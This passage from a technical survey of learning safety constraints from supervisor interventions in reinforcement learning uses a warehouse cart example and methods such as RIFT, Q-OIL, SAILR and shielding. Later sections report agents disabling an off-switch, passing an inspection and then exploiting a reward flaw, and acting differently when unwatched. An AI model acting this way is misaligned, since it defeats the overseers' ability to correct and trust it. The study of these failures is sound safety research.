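The agent needs to know where its actions lead, and it can't get this from the interventions. If the cart's model wrongly predicts that it can brake on the ramp, the cart will not recognise the trap. Errors in the learned set also spread backwards to earlier steps. If the set misses the constrained pair on the ramp, the computation still allows the cart onto the ramp. If the set wrongly forbids the third step of an aisle too narrow to reverse in, the computation closes the whole aisle. The cart can then drive between the depot and the edge of the crossing forever without breaking a rule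 or reaching the goal. If the starting state is a trap, no policy can respect the learned set, so the agent should not set off.

Chance makes the strict rule impractical. Suppose the cart's wheels slip on the first step down the aisle once in 1,000 runs, and it slides onto the ramp. The strict rule now forbids the aisle. A less strict version computes the lowest achievable probability of a violation after each action:

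$$q(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (s,a) \in \hat{C} \\ \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} q(s',a') & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with a value of zero once the cart reaches the goal. This gives 1 for the ramp and 0.001 for the aisle. The developer then has to decide whether 0.001 is acceptable, which turns the hard constraint into a soft one.

### The geometry of avoiding interventions

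Pronovost and colleagues arrive at the same restricted choices using $\phi(s,a)$, the probability that the supervisor intervenes on a state-action pair. Their intervention-constrained decision process keeps an action in a state only if some policy with the lowest possible intervention rate uses it there, and drops states that have no such action. They prove that if some policy avoids interventions entirely, the policies that do so are exactly those that stay within this process. If the supervisor intervenes on exactly the forbidden pairs, the process allows the same actions as backward removal in every state the agent can safely reach.

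Their geometric result describes a policy by how often it uses each pair:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_t \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

If policies may choose at random, the achievable sets of frequencies $d^\pi(s,a)$ form a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. The expected intervention rate, $\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$, is linear in these frequencies, so it takes its minimum on a face of the polytope, which can be a corner, an edge or a larger flat side. Minimising interventions therefore restricts the agent to one face but, unless that face is a corner, doesn't determine which point on it to choose.

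If the cart always completes one of the four routes, the polytope is a tetrahedron with one corner per route. If the supervisor would intervene on all three unsafe routes, only the aisle corner remains. If the supervisor doesn't know about the people behind the back door, the edge between the aisle and back-door corners remains. If the supervisor objects only to the crossing, a triangle remains.

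Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the gap between the best and worst true returns on the face. In these three cases the gap is 0, 1 and 2, respectively. If the gap is at most $\varepsilon$, every intervention-free policy has a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best on the face. If the face contains more than one point, no fixed rule for choosing a point is right for every task, because some reward makes another point better.

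A supervisor who blocks only catastrophes will usually leave a large face, because many safe policies do the task badly. If the cart is also allowed to wait or drive in circles, the face includes policies that never reach the goal. A supervisor could shrink the face by blocking every inefficient action, but the learner could then no longer tell from the blocks which actions are dangerous.

### Lunar Lander with and without a prior policy

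RLIF, an earlier method by Luo and colleagues, gives the agent a reward of −1 for an intervention and 0 otherwise, with a small bonus for acting randomly. Once the agent avoids interventions, this objective gives it no further reward for doing the task. This explains why RLIF's simulated lander stayed in the air instead of landing.

Pronovost and colleagues' own method, RIFT, also uses a prior policy $\pi_0$, which usually comes from copying demonstrations. It maximises

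$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)]\big)\Big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the prior's. When the weight $\omega$ is close to zero, avoiding interventions comes first, and $\log \pi_0(a \mid s)$ then acts as a reward for choosing among the intervention-free policies. The prior thus stands in for the missing task reward. The exact optimum never has a higher intervention rate than the prior, and it has a lower one unless the prior's rate is already minimal.

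The researchers tested both methods on Lunar Lander and two simulated walking or running robots, using only simulated supervisors. By default, the supervisor ended the run with an emergency stop when the agent's action was worse than the best one by more than a threshold, according to a policy trained on the true reward. The researchers then evaluated the agents without the supervisor. The table shows the share of successful landings when the stop came some steps late.

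| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |

RIFT also worked well despite supervisor errors. When the supervisor overlooked 99% of the steps that met its criterion, RIFT still landed in 95% of runs, compared with 20% for RLIF. Unnecessary stops lowered RIFT's success rate more because they cut runs short. When these stops were frequent enough that 99% of full-length runs would have had at least one, both methods succeeded in about 60% of runs.

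However, "success" here means a high task score, so these figures don't show whether the agent respected a constraint set. When the supervisor objected only to sideways movement, the RIFT agent sometimes crashed into the ground, which this supervisor had never tried to prevent. A prior can make a policy more useful, but it doesn't reliably supply a constraint that the supervisor left out. The prior also has to contain information about the task. RIFT hardly improved a prior that was trained only on interventions and landed almost half the time.

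The simulated supervisors may not resemble people either. *Q-OIL* uses held-out interventions by real people to test a similar rule, based on how bad the current action is. The rule predicted 45% of the interventions, but only 11% of the interventions it predicted happened. A rule based on stalled progress did better, with 61% and 18%. These people were helping robots complete tasks, so someone watching only for danger might be more predictable.

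### When the task reward is known

Pronovost and colleagues point out that any known part of the task can be added to the objective as an extra reward. With the full reward, the agent no longer needs a prior to choose its behaviour. A lander with a proper reward for landing, for example, would have a reason to come down. The agent looks for the point on the face with the highest return, and because the return is also linear in the frequencies, at least one corner of the face is always optimal.

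*Q-OIL* studies learning from interventions with a known reward, which is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. It gives the agent a bonus for a person's corrective actions, so that the agent explores in their direction without having to copy them exactly. This is sensible because the corrections were often poor. The researchers estimate that they led to the goal in 3.2 times the optimal number of steps, compared with 1.9 times for demonstrations, and that 30% of the corrections moved the robot further from the goal.

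A bonus for corrections can teach the agent to get into situations that need correcting. Suppose the cart receives a bonus of 3 each time someone turns it round at the crossing. If driving to the edge and back carries a penalty of 2, the cart gains 1 on every trip. Q-OIL prevents this with two value estimates. One includes the bonus for the current action but takes all future values from the other, which includes only the task reward. The bonus therefore raises the value of turning back at the edge, but not the value of driving there from the depot. In a grid-world test with a single estimate, the bonus spread to all visited states and the agent got stuck.

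Using a pair of real robot arms, Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of attempts to put a bottle in a backpack pocket and 70% of attempts to pour coffee beans. The best alternative, which combined ordinary reinforcement learning with copying the corrections, succeeded in 0% and 30%. Q-OIL also needed fewer interventions in both tasks. But it does not learn a constraint set, and the bonus does not forbid the action that the person replaced. Q-OIL could help the cart reach the goal quickly, but something else would have to keep the cart off the crossing.

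### Masks, penalties, budgets and slack

An optimiser can take account of the learned set in several ways. The table shows what the cart would do under each, again assuming a perfect learned set. The returns exclude any penalty for violations.

| Method | Setting | Cart's behaviour | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask after backward removal | None | Aisle | 6 |
| Penalty per violation | 1.5 | Crossing or ramp | 8 |
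| Penalty per violation | 2.5 | Aisle | 6 |
| Budget for expected violations | 0.01 per run | Crossing in 1% of runs, otherwise aisle | 6.02 |
| Permitted loss of task value | 1 | Crossing or ramp | 8 |
| Permitted loss of task value | 2 | Aisle | 6 |

Of these methods, only the mask enforces the learned constraint set at every step, including during training. The others change the agent's objective, so they work only as well as the agent optimises it.

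To make the aisle better, the penalty on the crossing has to exceed 2, the difference between 8 and 6. When the aisle takes 12 steps, the penalty has to exceed 10. In a larger problem, the developer doesn't know in advance how large the penalty must be, because that depends on the best safe policy, which the agent is trying to find. A very large penalty avoids this calculation but tends to make learning harder.

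With a budget of 0.01 violations per run, the cart's best policy is to take the crossing once in 100 runs, for an expected return of $0.99 \times 6 + 0.01 \times 8 = 6.02$. The optimiser will use up the budget whenever a violation increases the return, even if the average gain is only 0.02 per run.

Many algorithms enforce a budget by raising a penalty during training when the agent exceeds the budget and lowering it otherwise. For the cart, the best choice in every run is an unsafe route if the penalty is below 2 and the aisle if it is above 2. An algorithm that fully reoptimises after each adjustment would therefore swing between the two. Its average over training could meet the budget even though the last policy, which the developer deploys, violates the constraint in every run. Real algorithms change more gradually, but Wagener and colleagues describe these methods as numerically unstable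 and say that the best-known ones have no safety guarantee during training.

### Giving priority to the task

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) puts the task first and limits how much task value the agent may give up to avoid harm. The paper calls this limit the slack. In its example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, and the owner may tolerate some dirt if going around the rug takes ten times as long.

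Their algorithm finds the minimum slack by solving the task without constraints, solving it again with every harmful action disabled, and taking the difference in value. For the cart, this is $8 - 6 = 2$. A slack of 1 permits only the three unsafe routes. Each involves one violation, so accepting a lower return would not reduce violations, and the cart takes the crossing or the ramp. A cart that could choose its route at random would do better by taking the aisle half the time, for an average return of 7.

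The planner also divides the slack among steps. With discount factor $\gamma$, each action may lose at most $(1-\gamma)$ times the total slack. This keeps the overall loss within the limit, but it suits many small detours better than one large one. With $\gamma = 0.95$, choosing the aisle lowers the cart's discounted return by about 2.7, all at the first step. Applied literally, the rule would require a total slack of about 54 to allow this choice.

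In experiments with a box-pushing robot and a car that can splash pedestrians, the minimum slack was typically within 15% of the expected task cost. Raising the slack from 40% to 100% of the minimum tended to reduce harm and changed the task cost little. This suggests that avoiding harm added little to the task cost in these two small grid worlds, but the experiments provide little evidence about tasks in which every safe route is long.

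The second calculation has no solution when the task is impossible without harm. The algorithm then returns an infinite slack, and the user has to choose a finite one. The agent does the task and tries to limit the harm. This is reasonable when the harm is dirt on a rug but not when it is hitting people, and Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their method to harms that are not safety-critical. Under a hard constraint, the agent would instead have reason to refuse the task.

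A developer can also set both limits. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues) combines a slack on task value with a budget for each category of harm. The two limits may conflict. With a slack of 1, the cart needs an average return of at least 7, so it has to take an unsafe route in at least half its runs. A budget of 0.01 allows an unsafe route in only 1% of runs, so no policy satisfies both limits. The smallest slack compatible with the budget is $8 - 6.02 = 1.98$.

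The method also handles harms that depend on a whole sequence of actions, such as driving fast through puddles for more than a quarter of a trip. It learns a small controller that tracks the relevant history, then adds the controller's memory to the state so that the planner can treat the constraint like any other. However, the controller learns from labelled trips, so it can miss harmful patterns just as a blocker can miss harmful actions.

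### SAILR

In SAILR, Wagener and colleagues' algorithm, the overseer compares each proposed action with the backup policy $\mu$. It estimates the discounted probability of failure, $\bar{Q}(s,a)$, if the agent takes action $a$ and the backup policy then takes over, and it steps in when

$$\bar{Q}(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,\mu) > \eta,$$

that is, when the action is riskier than the backup policy's choice by more than a threshold $\eta$.

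Suppose the backup policy always takes the aisle and turns back from the edge of the crossing. The overseer intervenes at the depot because the step onto the ramp has a high estimated risk and the backup policy's choice has none. It lets the cart drive to the edge of the crossing because the backup policy can still turn back from there. If the cart ends up on the ramp anyway, the overseer does nothing, because the backup policy would make the same choice. A rule based on absolute risk would keep intervening there, even though the backup policy has no better action.

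The surrogate decision process is the same as the original, except that each takeover ends the learner's run with a reward of −1. It doesn't require a separate simulator, because the agent acts in the real environment with the overseer active and the algorithm cuts each recorded run at the first intervention.

The overseer compares each action with the backup policy's choice. The action with the lowest estimated risk can't be worse than that choice, so every state has at least one permitted action. This has the same effect as backward removal, and the proof depends on it. If a state had no permitted action, no finite penalty would be certain to keep the agent out. Suppose a parcel worth 10 is on the ramp, and a human presses a stop button when the cart is about to roll on. The cart receives −1 for the first step, 10 for the parcel and −1 when the human stops it, for a total of 8. This beats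 the aisle, so the cart learns to go up the ramp, and nobody stops it there in deployment. Wagener and colleagues therefore require that, wherever a stop button overrules the agent, the agent also has an action of its own that would not trigger the button.

SAILR assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so continuing is never worse than ending the run. The cart's usual rewards break this assumption. When the aisle takes 12 steps and is worth −2, the cart scores higher by heading for the ramp, because the overseer ends the run at once and it loses only 1. This problem is solved by giving the cart 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step, with discounting to favour short routes.

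The earlier guarantee for the policy that acts alone is a special case of

$$\text{failure}(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; \bar{Q}(\text{start}, \mu) + \frac{\min(\sigma + \eta,\, 2\gamma)}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the amount by which the risk estimates may be too optimistic from one step to the next, and $\varepsilon$ is again the learner's shortfall in the surrogate process. During training, the learner and overseer together satisfy the same bound without $\varepsilon$, whatever the learner proposes.

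These conditions are demanding. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the middle term is below 0.01 only if $\sigma + \eta$ is below 0.0001. Returns can be as high as 100 on this scale, so a policy that falls short by 1% of that has $\varepsilon = 1$, and the bound on its failure probability is useless. A larger penalty helps, because the last term is $\varepsilon$ divided by the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 100, the same shortfall adds only 0.01 to the bound, though learning may become harder.

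Discounting also gives late failures little weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure that is certain to happen at step 500 counts as a failure probability of only 0.7%. A developer who cares equally about every step of a long run would want a discount factor much closer to 1, but a larger discount factor makes the middle term larger.

An overly cautious overseer may reduce the return. The learned policy's return falls short of any comparison policy's by at most $2P/(1-\gamma) + \varepsilon$, where $P$ is the discounted probability that the overseer would overrule the comparison policy. The best safe policy for the cart takes the aisle and is never overruled, so its $P$ is zero. Elsewhere, better risk estimates can give the agent more choices. Wagener and colleagues show that planning $k$ steps ahead reduces the error from $\sigma$ to $\gamma^k\sigma$, with almost the same calculation as for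 $q$ above.

In reported experiments on simulated robotics tasks, SAILR had only a small fraction of the standard methods' unsafe training runs, performed competitively and could act safely without the overseer. This is good evidence that a policy can learn to respect a constraint even when nothing enforces it. However, the overseer knew which states were unsafe, so the experiments don't test the effect of errors in a constraint set learned from people.

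Ending runs at interventions is itself a strong incentive to avoid them. Pronovost and colleagues tried it on Lunar Lander with no penalty, and the agent still learned to avoid interventions, but its success rate collapsed. They therefore let RIFT estimate the value of continuing after a stop. In SAILR the incentive is useful because the agent also has a task reward that it can earn only by continuing.

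### Why optimisation finds the misses

Now suppose the learned set misses the back door but is otherwise correct. After backward removal, the cart can choose between the back door and the aisle. A demonstrator's prior might assign 60% probability to the aisle, 30% to the crossing, 8% to the ramp and 2% to the back door. Whether the cart takes the back door depends on how it chooses between the two remaining routes.

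| Basis for the choice | Runs through the back door | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness, as in RLIF | 50% | 6.5 |
| The prior policy, as in RIFT | 3.2% | 6.03 |
| The known reward | 100% | 7 |

Optimising the known reward alone gives the highest return but also the most safety violations. The route through the back door earns a higher return than the aisle because it doesn't avoid the people. Following the prior keeps the violation rate low because the demonstrator rarely used the back door, but it would also make the cart forgo a harmless shortcut that demonstrators rarely used.

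The effect is stronger when there are more routes. A warehouse might have 900 safe routes and 100 unsafe shortcuts, each shorter than any safe route. If the learned set wrongly permits each shortcut with an independent probability of 1%, it permits one on average. A cart that picks a permitted route at random then takes an unsafe shortcut in about 0.1% of runs. A cart that always takes the shortest permitted route does so in every run if the set permits at least one shortcut, which has probability $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. Reducing that probability to 1% would require an error rate of about 0.01% per shortcut.

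False alarms don't have this effect. If the learned set wrongly forbids 1% of the safe routes, the cart still has about 891 others and loses little. An average error rate that counts misses and false alarms equally therefore poorly predicts how the optimised agent will behave. Improving the optimiser doesn't make the agent safer either. A weak optimiser that compares ten random permitted routes will find the missed shortcut only about 1% of the time, while a thorough one always finds it. The Road Runner agent discovered its corner trick late, which fits this pattern.

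Stricter enforcement does not help here, because all of these methods use the same learned set. A mask permits the back door, a penalty never applies to it, and a violation there uses none of the budget. With the 0.01 budget, the cart would go through the back door in 99% of runs and take the crossing in the other 1%. The algorithm would record 0.01 violations per run, but the true number would be 1.

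Optimisation makes the misses easier to find while the supervisor is still present. A supervisor who checks 300 random permitted runs in the warehouse has only about a 28% chance of seeing a single missed shortcut, whereas checking one run of the optimised cart is enough to see it. The developer can then add the missing label, optimise again and repeat until the supervisor accepts the chosen route. Each round removes at least one miss, so with one miss on average, about two rounds should usually be enough.

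This procedure checks only the best route for the current reward and layout. Suppose the learned set also fails to rule out an unsafe fifth route with a return of 5. The supervisor will never see the cart take that route while the aisle has a return of 6, but the cart will take it as soon as building works lengthen the aisle to 12 steps and lower its return below 5.

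## What changes when the supervisor leaves

Premise 4 is that the supervisor's departure does not change how the agent behaves. This is easy to satisfy if the cart plans its routes from the learned constraint set, because the set stays the same whether or not anyone is watching. But many agents learn their policy from supervised runs, in which the supervisor is effectively part of the environment. A policy that works well there may be dangerous once the supervisor is gone.

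### Relying on rescue

Suppose the supervisor reacts to every attempt at the crossing, and the reward does not penalize interventions. What the cart learns then depends on what the supervisor does next.

| What happens when the cart attempts the crossing | Return from the attempt | Return from the aisle | Route the cart learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor pushes it safely across | 8 | 6 | Crossing |
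| The supervisor turns it back and it takes the aisle | 4 | 6 | Aisle |
| The supervisor ends the run | −2 | 6 | Aisle |
| The supervisor ends the run, and the goal pays nothing | −2 | −4 | Crossing |

In the first case, training appears to go perfectly. The cart gets the best possible return and nobody is hurt. On its first run alone, it attempts the crossing with nobody to push it across safely. In all four cases the supervisor objects to the same constrained pair, so the learned constraint set could be correct every time. The policies differ because the interventions lower the cart's return by different amounts.

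Ending the run when the supervisor stops the cart works well if the reward for reaching the goal is 10. The stopped cart gets a penalty of 1 for the step to the edge and 1 for the step it attempts, and it loses the chance to reach the goal. If there is no reward for reaching the goal, two penalized steps are better than the four it takes to drive down the aisle, so the cart learns to get itself stopped. In deployment, it still heads for the crossing, but nobody stops it.

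Rewards like this are common. In Chirra and colleagues' example, a self-driving car's reward is simply the time to its destination, and an intervention that ends the trip also ends the loss of time. If each step costs 1, an agent stopped after $k$ steps with a penalty $p$ has a return of $-k-p$. It prefers this to the best safe route, with return $R$, whenever

$$p < -R - k.$$

For the cart with an unrewarded goal, the penalty has to exceed 2. If the aisle takes 12 steps, the penalty has to exceed 10. SAILR avoids the problem by requiring nonnegative rewards.

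Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) explain in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that if being shut down gives a return of zero, an agent gains by getting itself shut down when its future return would be negative and by preventing shutdown when it would be positive. The incentive to prevent shutdown is useful if the agent can only do so by behaving safely, but less useful if it can also disable the stop button.

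### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the Markov decision process to cover interventions. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a function

$$\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

which gives the probability that the environment receives action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without a supervisor, this is just $\pi(a \mid s)$. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it can also represent a supervisor who inspects what the agent would do elsewhere before letting it act. As *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes explicit, the agent chooses its action without seeing the result of the modification.

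Suppose the supervisor turns the cart back from the edge of the crossing on 80% of attempts and overlooks the rest. A successful crossing still earns a reward of 8. Standard algorithms respond differently to this supervisor depending on how they estimate the value of what comes next.

| Algorithm | What it uses to value the next step | Response to interventions | Cart's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best available action | Ignores them | Crossing |
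| Virtual Sarsa | The action its policy would choose | Ignores them | Crossing |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action the environment received | Allows for future ones but not the current one | Aisle |
| Evolution strategies | Nothing; it compares the total returns of whole policies | Allows for all of them | Aisle |

The reason that Q-learning ignores interventions is visible in its target equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

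The Bellman optimality equation does not include $\mathcal{P}_A$. The value of an action depends on its reward and on the best next action, even if the supervisor would never allow that next action. The cart therefore keeps heading for the crossing. In training it goes back and forth until the supervisor overlooks an attempt, so its average return is 0, while the aisle would give it 6. Leike and colleagues had explained such differences by whether an algorithm learns about the policy it follows or about another one. Langlois and Everitt show that this isn't the deciding factor, because Virtual Sarsa learns about its own policy and still ignores interventions.

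An agent that ignores interventions satisfies premise 4 in a sense, since it chooses the same actions with and without the supervisor. But it learns nothing from being stopped, so the constraint has to be imposed another way, such as through a penalty or a mask built from the learned constraint set. The advantage of ignoring interventions is that the supervisor can see during training what the agent would do alone.

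The proofs for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa also require that the environment receives every action in every state infinitely often. A supervisor who blocks every attempt to cross prevents this. The cart would then have no data on crossing, and its estimate of the value of crossing would depend on how the developer initialised it or on how a neural network generalises from other actions.

### Recording the proposed or the executed action

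When the supervisor turns the cart back, the training log can record either the action the cart proposed ("go on") or the action that was executed ("turn back"). The algorithms above record the executed action. Leike and colleagues had to change their implementation of Rainbow, a deep-learning version of Q-learning, to do the same.

If the log records the executed action, it contains "go on" only for the attempts the supervisor overlooked. All of those reached the goal, so Q-learning values going on from the edge at 9. It values turning back at 7, because the cart could return to the depot and try the crossing again. If the log records the proposed action instead, the interventions seem to be part of the environment. "Go on" then usually leads back to the depot, so the cart values it at 5.8 and turning back at 5. The aisle is now the better choice from the depot.

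The cart now takes the aisle both with and without the supervisor, but it has not learned that going on is bad. If its wheels slip and it ends up at the edge, it will still go on, because 5.8 is more than 5. A penalty above 1 for each intervention would correct this if the log attaches the penalty to the proposed action. If the log attaches it to the executed action, the cart learns to avoid turning back, even though the supervisor wanted it to turn back. It is probably safest to log the proposed action, the executed action and the intervention.

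Recording the proposed action works if the intervention depends only on the state and what the policy does there. If the supervisor also considers how the agent would behave in other states, the same proposal in the same state can have different results, and the log no longer describes a fixed environment.

### An agent that passes the inspection

Langlois and Everitt tested this kind of supervisor in a small environment. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. It can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent is about to act in reality, the supervisor first runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw, the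 supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3.

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment.

| Policy | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
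| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Intended behaviour | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

The evolution strategy found a policy that behaves well during the inspection and badly afterwards. This policy had the highest total reward, so the strategy selected it without any representation of a supervisor. Langlois and Everitt write that the Q-learning agent is arguably preferable despite its low reward, because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

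They distinguish two ways an agent can adapt to interventions. It can change its policy so that the supervisor has no reason to step in now, either by behaving safely or by only appearing to. It can also move to states where the supervisor has less control. Empirical Sarsa does only the second, and here it moves into the simulation, where there is no oversight.

In Leike and colleagues' off-switch environment, the agent has a 50% chance of being stopped in a corridor unless it first detours to a button that disables the switch. In Langlois and Everitt's version, Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy pressed the button, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not. In a second environment, the agent can pick up a small reward by drinking whisky, after which most of its actions are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa made the mistake of drinking it, because they ignored this modification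 of their actions just as they had ignored the off-switch.

An algorithm that ignores a supervisor's override will also ignore a steering fault, unless the developer logs them differently. The developer should log the executed action for overrides the agent should disregard, and the proposed action for faults it should avoid.

These results are for tiny environments in which the agent stores a separate value for each state and action. They also leave out policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely and are widely used with neural networks. Langlois and Everitt also tested one such method, REINFORCE, which behaved differently from all four algorithms, but they left the explanation to future work. Another, A2C, learned to press the button in Leike and colleagues' experiments, so policy-gradient agents don't necessarily ignore interventions.

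### Rescues predict failures

A result in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) suggests how a developer could find out whether an agent relies on its supervisor without letting it act alone. In the paper, a "student" agent trains under an automatic teacher, which resets the student to a safe state whenever it enters a danger zone. A rescue doesn't reduce the student's reward, but the training algorithm limits the expected number of rescues per run.

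Until the first rescue, a run with the teacher is identical to a run without one. A student acting alone can therefore fail only in runs where the teacher would have rescued it, or in runs where it would have failed despite the teacher. This gives

$$P(\text{failure alone}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{rescues}] + \mathbb{E}[\text{failures with the teacher}],$$

with both expectations taken per run. As in the earlier calculation, 300 independent runs of a frozen policy without a rescue or a failure put the probability of failure alone below about 1%. For the cart that the supervisor always pushes across, the bound is 100%, even though its supervised runs contain no violations at all. This makes attempted catastrophes, which Saunders and colleagues counted for their Pong agents, a much better warning sign than actual ones.

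The inequality has limits when the supervisor is human. Neither term counts violations that nobody notices, so it doesn't cover them. It also holds only if the agent behaves the same way up to the first rescue whether or not the supervisor is there, and the agent won't if it can tell the difference.

### Experiments that removed the supervisor

Turchetta and colleagues tested their students in Lunar Lander without a teacher. During training, a "narrow" teacher kept the lander inside a tight funnel above the landing pad, while a "wide" one gave it more room. A third started with the narrow funnel and switched to the wide one at a point chosen by testing different schedules on earlier students.

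| Teacher | Average failures in all of training | Failure rate alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,228.8 | 7.9% |
| Narrow funnel | 1.0 | 30.0% |
| Wide funnel | 3.4 | 17.6% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 10.5% |

Students trained with the narrow funnel failed least during training but most often without the supervisor, because the funnel had kept them out of large parts of the environment and given them little practice with the situations they would later face. With a simpler neural network, the narrow and wide funnels led to nearly the same failure rate (15.9% and 17.6%), so the size of the effect depends on the learner. Switching teachers gave the lowest failure rate of the three supervised methods with this network too.

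A simpler task shows how a gentle intervention can create reliance. The student had to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes in the ice. When the teacher only moved it back one step, the student learned to reach the goal, but its performance levelled off because it had come to recover from mistakes in a way that was impossible without the teacher. When the teacher always sent it back to the start, it never learned to reach the goal. The best schedule began with one-step resets and ended with resets to the start. Students trained this way reached the goal in 96% of runs alone, compared with 83% to 85% for those that had only one-step resets.

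Other experiments used a shield, a program that uses a model of the environment to identify unsafe actions and remove them from the agent's choices. This resembles the mask with backward removal. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), an agent learned six navigation tasks in which it could see only part of its surroundings. The table gives the average number of violations, with at most one per episode.

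| Use of the shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |
| Suddenly removed after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradually removed | 27 | 5 |

Gradual removal means applying the shield with a probability that falls from 1 to 0. Whenever the shield is off, the agent may take an unsafe action and get a negative reward, so it learns to avoid such actions before the shield is gone. This worked very well here, but a human supervisor who copied it would have to deliberately let some dangerous actions through. The paper recommends switching off a shield when violations are unfortunate but not safety-critical, so the recommendation doesn't cover hard constraints.

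Penalizing blocked actions did not work well in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), although it seems safer because the agent can learn from the penalty without doing any harm. In a two-player version of Snake, agents received −100 for each action the shield blocked. When tested without the shield, they still had more violations than an agent that had trained without one. A suggested explanation is that the shield acts several steps before a collision, so the agent never sees how the penalty relates to the danger.

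In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* (2022), Evans, Betz and colleagues had better results with a penalty. They trained a one-tenth-scale racing car under a supervisor that checked whether each steering action would leave the car able to stay on the track. If not, the supervisor steered towards the centre line instead and, as in SAILR, the learner's episode ended with a reward of −1. The learner received no other reward.

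In simulation, the supervised cars never crashed while learning. The researchers then removed the supervisor and ran 20 test laps for each of three training runs per track. On one track, the cars completed 95% of laps, compared with 70% for cars that had learned by crashing. That is a good result for a learner, but removing the supervisor still raised the crash rate from zero to one in 20 laps.

They also trained a physical car from scratch in about ten minutes, over two laps. It then drove without the supervisor on the training track and on a second one, but the paper gives no failure rate for these tests. The car's constant speed probably helps the method, because a car that can't stop has to keep following the track, whereas the lander could stay in the air.

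In all of these experiments, the supervisor was a program with a fixed rule. If a human supervisor tired, or relaxed as the agent improved, the number of rescues would be a less reliable measure of how much the agent depends on the supervisor. None of the experiments removed the supervisor from an agent that had learned its constraints from people, so the failure rates don't include failures caused by dangers those constraints miss.

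### Agents that can tell whether anyone is watching

So far, the agent has had no information about whether the supervisor is present. In Leike and colleagues' absent-supervisor environment, it can see this in every episode. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. The short path crosses a tile that carries a penalty of 30, but only if the supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes, chosen at random. The agent is meant to take the long path every time.

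Both agents tested, Rainbow and A2C, learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. This is the optimal policy for the reward they received, so a better learning algorithm would not have helped. Leike and colleagues compare this behavior to that of the diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test.

The obvious remedy is to hide the supervisor. Suppose the cart gets a penalty of 30 for taking the crossing, but only when someone is watching. If the cart assigns probability $p$ to being watched, the crossing is worth $8 - 30p$. The aisle is worth 6, so the cart takes the aisle as long as $p$ is above 1/15, or about 6.7%. With a hidden supervisor who watches half of the runs, the crossing is worth −7, so the cart avoids it.

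But other things may give the supervisor away. Suppose the lights are off in 75% of the unwatched runs and 5% of the watched ones. When the cart finds the lights off, the probability that someone is watching is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.75} = 6.25\%.$$

The crossing is now worth 6.125, slightly more than the aisle, so the cart learns to cross in the dark. Leike and colleagues note that such correlates are unavoidable. Whether hiding the supervisor works also depends on the task. If the aisle takes 12 steps and is worth −2, the cart crosses whenever it estimates the probability of being watched at less than one third. An agent that keeps learning after the supervisor has left for good will find that the penalty has stopped.

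Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections, which have the same limits. They also suggest penalizing statistical dependence between the agent's actions and the supervisor's presence. The penalty removes the agent's reason to behave differently when the supervisor is absent, but the developer has to know which variable to use, and the agent may respond to the lights instead.

Another option is to learn a constraint set, which the developer can apply in every run so that the penalty no longer depends on anyone's presence. But the learned constraints may themselves depend on the supervisor's presence. Every block happens while a supervisor is there, so the labels fit "forbid the crossing when a supervisor is in view" as well as "forbid the crossing". If the learner also treats unwatched runs as evidence of safety, the first rule fits better. The supervisor should therefore be absent from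 the agent's observations, for example by watching through a camera that is always there. The learner should again count a lack of intervention as evidence of safety only when someone was watching.

### Language models that recognise tests

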